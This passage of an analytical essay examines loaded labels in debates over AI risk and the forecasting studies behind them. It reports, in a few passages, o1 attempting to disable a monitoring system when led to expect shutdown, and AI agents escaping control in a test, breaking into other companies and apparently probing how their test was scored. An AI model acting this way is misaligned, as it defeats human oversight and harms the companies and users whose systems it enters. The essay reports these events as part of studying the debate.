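The general claim therefore meets the consensus condition. The requirement of deliberate tactics is usually not met, because someone who last tried a free chatbot in 2023 may just be out of date. The date of a statement also matters. In December 2024 Marcus wrote that nobody had robustly solved language models' trouble with mathematical reasoning, which was defensible then but would be much harder to defend now.

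Later results contradict the claim that AI progress has stopped, though people could reasonably suspect it in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 followed that November, and Rosenberg considered it an impressive leap. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later.

A more careful claim is that making models bigger brings diminishing returns. Marcus told Newton that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute". A better model does not by itself refute the claim, because its makers may have changed more than its size. Someone who argues for diminishing returns is taking part in a technical argument and, unlike someone who says progress has stopped, does not contradict the record.

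The claim that the risk of extinction is negligible is a forecast, and nobody can check it against an outcome. The scholarly definition of denialism requires an expert consensus, but experts' estimates of the risk run from almost zero to almost certain, so a person who calls it negligible is not a denialist in that sense. The lack of consensus does not show that the risk is small either, so an opponent who uses "doomer" to suggest that the danger is imaginary is also treating an open question as settled.

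Some of the evidence behind the forecast can be checked. Newton cited OpenAI's report that its model o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of tests where it was led to believe that it would be shut down. Someone who said that no AI system had ever acted against its overseers would be denying a documented result. But people can accept that result and still disagree about extinction, because OpenAI designed the test to see how the model would misbehave, and misbehaviour in a laboratory test doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow.

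### Which "hype" came true?

"Hype" can be tested more directly, since many of the claims that critics dismissed came with a date.

| Claim | Who called it hype | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 would make ChatGPT a PhD-level expert (OpenAI, August 2025) | Marcus | Failed at the launch, though later models did expert work in some fields |
| AI can do things that require human judgement or creativity (AI companies, by 2024) | Bender and Hanna | Undecided as a general claim, though AI has helped to prove a major conjecture |
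| Generative AI will support a large and profitable industry (Newton, December 2024) | Marcus, who called AI "wildly overhyped" | Large: came true. Profitable: undecided |
| ChatGPT would soon devastate office jobs (some observers, late 2022) | Bender and Hanna, of similar claims | Failed |
| Capable robots will threaten most kinds of job in the fairly near future (Mounk) | A reader of his essay | Undecided |
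| AI could cause human extinction (researchers and executives, 2023) | Bender and Hanna | Undecided |

These six claims are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often a charge of hype is correct. They do show that such a charge can be right about a product and wrong about the technology. Marcus judged GPT-5 fairly as it stood in its first week. He had also said in 2023 that generative AI "could come to a fairly swift end", at least at the valuations of the time, and a year later that it would "soon flame out". But in a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited in Rosenberg's essay for VentureBeat, 85% of organisations had increased their investment in AI in 2025 and 91% planned to do so again in 2026.

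But investment does not guarantee profit, so the survey does not settle the argument about a bubble. One reader of Mounk's essay thought language models could never pay for themselves, because serving more customers always requires more expensive equipment. Newton also predicted that many people would gladly pay OpenAI $200 a month or more. He did not say how many, so the prediction is hard to check.

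The evidence on jobs is also mixed. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, so the sudden collapse that some people predicted in 2022 did not happen. But in August, *No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Mounk's forecast also depends on robots that are not yet in wide use.

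A claim can be hype in one sense and still be true. Bender and Hanna objected partly to the message that schools and companies must buy AI immediately or fall behind. Better models do not refute that objection. If 95% of companies' AI trial projects really were failing in the summer of 2025, many of the companies that waited probably lost little.

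## Labels in national politics and in one long exchange, autumn 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Futrelle lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry use. Security researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, but OpenAI called their actions "benign".

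METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the first break-in. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

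On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and drew about 169 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its makers intend, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development.

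### "Deniers", "doomers" and a "hoax"

The Nation published Futrelle's article on Monday 14 September under the headline "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". The headline treats the risk as an established fact, but the article covers two different risks. The companies' own disclosures establish that AI agents have broken into other people's computers, so anyone who says otherwise is denying a documented fact. Futrelle then discusses extinction, about which experts still disagree. "AI risk" covers both, so a reader who accepts "denier" because of the break-ins may also accept it for extinction.

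Osterhout's title presupposes even more, namely that certain men will destroy humanity, although the subtitle mentions only the "possibility" that AI will kill us all.

Euronews chose "Doomers vs boosters" for its 15 September guide to the dispute, which suggests that everyone fits one of two labels. Its translators did not always treat the two sides alike. In French, the doomers became "alarmistes" in the web address and the boosters became "partisans", or supporters, so only the doomers got a name that implies a fault. The Portuguese address calls the doomers "céticos" (sceptics), and the Turkish one contrasts "felaketçiler", roughly "catastrophists", with people who favour speed.

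President Trump had entered the dispute the day before. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy. He added them to his list of hoaxes, along with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He told a conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

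A hoax is a deliberate deception, so anyone who calls the AI danger a hoax is making a claim about what people believe as well as about AI. A listener can deny "The AI danger is a hoax", just as they can deny "That is hype". "I am the Hoax Buster" is harder to answer because it presupposes that there is a hoax, and a critic who says that Trump has not busted it leaves that assumption unchallenged. To support the accusation, Trump would have to show that people like Hubinger do not believe their own warnings. Instead he asked why the heads of AI companies would seek regulations that could cripple those companies, though they might do so because they are frightened.

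David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" and presupposes an organised interest that gains from fear. Groups that warn about AI do receive a great deal of money from foundations, but that doesn't make their claims false. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a military term for a campaign to manipulate opinion, timed for the November elections. They would need evidence of planning to show this. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the break-ins had been in the news since July.

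Reporters also used loaded words. Basu's news story describes Trump as declaring war on "the AI safety panic". A panic is excessive by definition, so the phrase takes the excess for granted, as "the AI hype" does. Dodd and Bradshaw's experiments suggest that a reporter's passing phrase might influence readers more than the president's posts do.

Some people used "doomer" while accepting that AI was dangerous. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argued that an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, showed that the real danger was mundane. He thought the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making this danger worse. The article's web address contains the words "the doomers are the risk". Testing whether the fixation increases the danger requires a comparison with companies whose leaders do not expect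 a catastrophe. Meta fits Korman's claim poorly. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, thinks extinction extremely unlikely, yet Meta's agents also broke into another company.

### The charge that doom talk serves executives

People on the left were suspicious of the same executives for different reasons. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three billionaires would all agree that their own products might be too dangerous, a question close to Trump's. She pointed out that they had spoken just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also expected the same people to profit from investment in both AI and AI safety.

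Lennard admitted that shares in AI companies had fallen after the warnings, which counts against the idea that the warnings were advertising. Her main charge was that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harm that AI was already doing. That could be true even if the executives were sincere, whereas Trump's "hoax" could not. Her headline is less carefully worded, because "doomsaying" suggests that the warnings are overwrought, and "real, existing harms" suggests that the harms they predict are not real.

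Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed on everybody else. He argued that critics should challenge the companies' framing rather than their probabilities, and complained that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best. He has a point, since training a language model does not make somebody an expert on whether machines could overpower a civilisation. But a story can suit a company and still be true, so critics who change the framing still need to ask how likely extinction is.

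*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) listed three versions of the charge, which were that the companies were advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that only large firms could meet. Alexander called all three "clearly false". He wrote that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

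This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as a marketing plan, and it rebuts literal claims of a "hoax" or "plot". Lennard's argument is unaffected because it was about the effects of the warnings. A sincere executive could still prefer rules that hurt competitors.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after Trump's posts, companies signed voluntary commitments with him called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

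No one can tell from this sequence whether any of the labels mattered. Trump signed the accord although he had called the danger a hoax, and nothing shows that being called a denier pushed him towards it. In the same weeks, the break-ins were still coming to light, the heads of the largest companies were asking for a slower pace, many members of Congress were calling for regulation, and elections were approaching. Any of these alone could have led him to sign.

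The administration also renamed the technology. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026) explains that an order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without altering the legal definition. Bentham would have called this a eulogistic name. The order also takes over the word that people worried about extinction had used for the machine they feared, and extends it in federal documents to tools such as spam filters.

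### Attacks on the people who gave the warnings

Many of the insults that September targeted individuals. The political scientist Ian Bremmer told Coxon he was surprised at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", although Coxon's post mentioned three years of research at the two companies. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that others described Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

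Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to measure this reaction. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. The White House reposted a message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

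He concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applied to the accusers as well as their targets. His figures show that the labels spread quickly, but people who agree often post about the same news on the same day, and some of the busiest accounts had no known link to the industry. He also searched only for attacks on one side, so he could not say whether the other side used words like "denier" just as often.

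Marcus criticised Coxon's claims, telling readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and calling such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". In the same article he defended Coxon's character against the attacks on him and said Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies were thinking. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander spent part of the autumn arguing over whether Pinker had also criticised ideas without attacking the people who held them.

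### The challenge and the four texts

Baum had once proposed calling Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, "unenlightened about AI". Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to defend his position in a public debate. This was a form of blocking, since Alexander was asking Pinker to argue openly for the judgement those words carried.

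On 26 September, Pinker (2026) used *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to decline the challenge to debate. He compared it to a duel in which he would fire into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that their outcome depends on who is in the audience. He thought it would be better to bet on predictions that people could check.

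Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates were bad for finding the truth and said that this had never been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it aloud to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a very long essay published on 23 November, used "Really? *Really?*" as the title of its first part.

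### The argument about AI

Pinker argued that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to a machine with "perfect omniscience". He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that his argument did not require omniscience. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will overtake people. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect this just below the human level. He also argued that intelligence behaves rather like a quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats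 and primates. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training. This supports ranking the models by intelligence, but it does not affect Pinker's point that even a brilliant machine would have to run experiments to learn some things.

Alexander's strongest evidence was how Pinker's earlier predictions had turned out. In 2022 the two had disagreed by email about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker had been more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. One blunder was failing to work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they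 would not. GPT-4 answered them easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of that time could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

The improvement since then has been very large, though whether it has been exponential depends on how one measures it. Alexander mentioned that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Pinker had underestimated what AI would be able to do, as he had in 2018 when he wrote that he knew of nobody trying to build artificial general intelligence.

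That record is a reason to distrust his forecasts of AI's abilities, but it does not show that capable AI will kill people, which was the other half of the dispute. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in the novelist's voice, summarises the two men's positions on that question. Pinker thought people were protected because machines depend on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expected people to hand over that control themselves. Benchmarks of AI's abilities cannot settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how people will behave.

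Pinker's November essay begins with a passage from one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which an AI brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", but the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. Any story with so much detail is unlikely to come true exactly, and quoting it makes it sound far-fetched. Alexander's own estimate, between one in five and one in three, was for extinction by any route. Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points".

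Pinker had made a more precise objection in 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". If a catastrophe requires several steps, its probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, but five at 80% each give about 33%, which is Alexander's higher figure. There may also be more than one route to a catastrophe, which would raise the total. So the length of the chain does not make the conclusion preposterous. Pinker and Alexander would have to compare their estimates for each step.

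### Did "preposterous" and "paranoid" describe ideas or people?

In his September letter, Pinker stood by calling most of the doomer scenarios "preposterous", but wrote that attacking an idea was different from attacking a person. He said that he had never called Alexander names like "paranoid" and that Alexander was taking criticism of a claim personally.

A scenario can be "preposterous" whoever believes it. The word does suggest that its believers have poor judgement, but a speaker can withdraw that suggestion, as Pinker did when he called Alexander's brilliance "enviable" and his integrity "inspiring". Calling a fear "paranoid", however, usually attributes it to a fault in the person who has it, much as Rosenberg attributed doubts about AI to grief, so it is hard to use the word without also describing that person.

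Alexander's accusation was also broader than the one Pinker denied. He had complained that Pinker's main contributions were "to say, or to boost other people saying", that people who fear AI do so because they are male, cannot be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles", are paranoid, and deserve to be laughed out of the room. Pinker could truthfully deny insulting Alexander even if he had passed on other people's insults about Alexander's group.

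Some of Pinker's remarks fall between criticism of ideas and criticism of people. In the 2023 comment he wrote that the community worried about AI shared members and "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the effective altruism movement. This criticizes how a group reasons and names nobody, but members will reasonably take it to be about them. It can also be fair, because a reader can check whether the group's arguments rest on weak assumptions, whereas a remark about somebody's sex or way of life gives a reader nothing of that kind to check.

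Alexander's own letter was personal. He said he would move on to "directly impugning your honor" and that he would like to watch Pinker squirm, though much of this was in a joking tone. "Dishonorable" is harsher than "preposterous", but Alexander presented it as an accusation he intended to support, so a reader could ask for the evidence. Pinker's language had not softened by November. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern about machine suffering "depraved", a moral condemnation of those who feel it.

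### What each conceded

| Subject | Pinker | Alexander | Did either move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debates | A poor way to find the truth | Agreed, but had wanted one anyway | Little disagreement to begin with |
| Tone | Apologised for any inadvertent offence, but kept "preposterous" | Regretted the pestering that his challenge had caused, but kept the accusation | Slightly, and only about manners |
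| AI's abilities | A mechanism good at some problems and not others | Will pass human intelligence at some point, then level off | No sign of it |
| Extinction | Most scenarios are preposterous | Between one in five and one in three | No sign of it |
| Policy | Safeguards such as liability for harm | Limits on computing power | Both already favoured some regulation |

Robbins thought that the two agreed on more than they admitted. In her view, both believed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, though she also reports that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on controlling them failed. She complained that the public could see "a frightened man and a calm man" but had little idea what they were arguing about.

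Four days after his essay, Pinker was a guest on a podcast. Shermer (2026) introduced it in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* by saying that Pinker thought the arguments for extinction deserved much more scrutiny. Alexander does not appear to have answered the essay by early December.

The exchange began as a complaint about two words and produced two open letters and a roughly 52-minute essay, so in this case objecting to labels led to arguments. But the two men had already disagreed about AI in 2022, and they spent part of their letters on whether one had insulted the other. Nobody can say whether they would have moved closer to agreement if Pinker had written "very unlikely" instead of "preposterous".

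### Three sentences without the loaded word

**"Time has run out for AI risk deniers."** Without "deniers", the writer has to say what people are wrong about. One version is "People who think AI agents cannot escape their makers' control are wrong." The companies' disclosures prove this. Another version is "People who think AI will not cause human extinction should change their minds." This needs an argument from the break-ins to extinction. Cotra's remark that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to a takeover could begin that argument, but she would have to explain the remaining steps and why people would fail to stop them.

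The subtitle of Pinker's letter is "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." A plainer version is "The dangers of AI are real, but warning people about extinction may do more harm than good." A writer would then have to identify the harm, such as despair or neglect of ordinary security, and show that it outweighs any good the warnings do. The plainer version also doesn't imply that the warnings are mistaken. A true warning can be counterproductive if it makes people give up, so Pinker has to argue separately that extinction is unlikely.

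**"Tech CEOs' doomsaying is a distraction from real, existing harms of AI."** Lennard's headline can be restated as "When the heads of AI companies warn of extinction, people pay less attention to the harm that AI is already doing." The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against this claim for ordinary readers, but it could still be true of legislators and newspapers. Somebody could test this by checking whether there were fewer bills and articles about data centres, classroom AI and surveillance in the months after September 2026 than in the months before.

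## Attempts to resolve the disagreement by other means, 2022 to 2026

Pinker and Alexander argued publicly, and each had a reputation to defend. Since 2022, researchers have also studied the disagreement about AI risk in calmer settings. Some held private, moderated discussions between people who disagreed. Others surveyed experts anonymously or compared experts' public arguments. These projects left little room for name-calling, so they give a rough idea of how much disagreement remains without it.

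### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated the chances of various disasters, discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

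Few people were persuaded. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts may have been more worried than others in their fields, since 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

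Readers of the results suggested that the two groups had not really understood each other. Scott Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction and had too little time to absorb them while considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted he had been unprepared to argue that AI was "underhyped" because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought the recent advances were hype.

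### Eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" people

The institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024.

The "skeptic" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Most came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, or by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

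Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for what divided them. Staff moderated most of these calls and an online forum, where they stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists.

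Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

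The groups persuaded each other even less than this small convergence suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

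Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill everybody, and that concerned people think commercial pressure will make AI companies careless. But the sceptics' summary left out one important argument from the concerned group, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

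Small changes of mind are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for a deciding question

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the 33 most promising.

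The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair, with one person from each group, was 22.7 percentage points apart. By their own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow that gap by roughly 5% on average, to about 21.5 points.

There is a mathematical reason why this figure is so low. Suppose a person thinks an event has probability *c*, and would put the risk at *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it did not. Their present estimate should then be:

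*p* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Evidence that would greatly alarm sceptics must seem unlikely to them, so it adds little to the expected convergence, though it could still change their minds if it appeared.

The sceptics said they wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, because theoretical arguments did not persuade them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 seem to be the kind of event they had in mind, though it is less clear whether the agents' behaviour would meet the terms of the METR question. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the break-ins changed their views.

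The groups agreed about some things that people often assume divide them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed greatly on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. But the sceptics still gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

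These sceptics did not deny that AI would become capable, and some disliked being called sceptics about its dangers. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another put the other group's name, "risk-concerned", in quotation marks, because he or she was concerned too.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had often wiped out less intelligent species when they arrived. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. A label that makes an opponent seem untrustworthy could weaken that signal, but the study did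 not test this.

### Would insults have made a difference?

Eight weeks of mostly polite conversation hardly brought the participants closer together, which suggests that loaded labels are not the main cause of the disagreement, at least among people willing to spend weeks discussing it.

That inference has limits. The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade and to offend. They had also formed their opinions before the project began, and moderators could not undo the effect of anything they had already heard about the other side. The language was not completely neutral either. Calling one group "concerned" suggests that the other is not, and one sceptic complained that the concerned side spent its time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios".

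Most importantly, nobody ran the same discussions with the labels allowed, so nobody knows whether the gap would have stayed the same or grown. Nobody has made this comparison for the disputes over invasive species and COVID-19 either. Researchers could make it by randomly assigning pairs of experts to one of two kinds of call. In one, a moderator would introduce the experts as "a doomer" and "an AI risk denier". In the other, the moderator would only state each expert's estimate. The researchers could record changes in those estimates and ask whether each expert wanted to speak to the other again.

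### What four years of evidence changed

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares predictions on 38 of the tournament's questions with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

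Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, including climate technology and nuclear weapons, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their views on existential risk. The results give reason to doubt the superforecasters' predictions about AI's abilities, though they do not show which group's estimate of extinction risk is better.

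By 2026 superforecasters and experts had come to similar views about how important AI would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May survey in which members of a standing panel predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. The groups also gave similar dates for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, provided it comes this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

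The two groups drew closer during those nine months even though words such as "doomer" and "denialist" were common. The labels had little chance to interfere, because panel members answer separately and need not argue with anyone. The panel's experts also include economists and industry leaders, a much broader group than the safety researchers of 2023. Agreeing that AI will be important also doesn't mean agreeing that it will be dangerous. 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

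Many experts are unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Labels such as "doomer" and "denialist" make people sound certain, so they fit few of these forecasters.

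The spread of estimates also depends heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. These estimates are far higher than the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100, but the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a financial crisis could qualify without any deaths.

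### Field's survey and the role of ignorance

Each side sometimes accuses the other of not knowing the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) noted that the online debate had become tribal, with labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist", and set out to learn what experts knew and believed. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

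Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The clusters overlapped, however. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but someone who holds both would be hard to describe as either a doomer or a denier.

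Field also asked the experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. This idea is one step in the usual argument for extinction risk. Field writes in the summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

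People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Concern about AI may also lead people to learn the term, since those who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, and 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts.

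Field tested whether information changes minds by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance.

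Only 87 people got past the reading, and a few minutes was little time for them to reconsider their worldview. But the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent about 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate barely changed. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. That may be true of some people, but these 11 knew the arguments and still rejected them.

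### Comparing arguments from podcast interviews

Another way to study a disagreement is to compare what each side has already said. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews by Lex Fridman, an American podcaster who often talks to scientists and technology executives for two or three hours. They released the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers nearly 500 episodes from 2018 to March 2026.

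They used language models to find each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects and to list the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into five types:

- facts about the present or past
- forecasts
- claims about what causes what
- definitions
- judgements about what is good or bad

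This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. For each of these, they used the models to look for the "roots" of the disagreement, meaning the differences that did not depend on any other difference.

| Type of premise | Share of the roots of disagreement | Share of all premises in the arguments |
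|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

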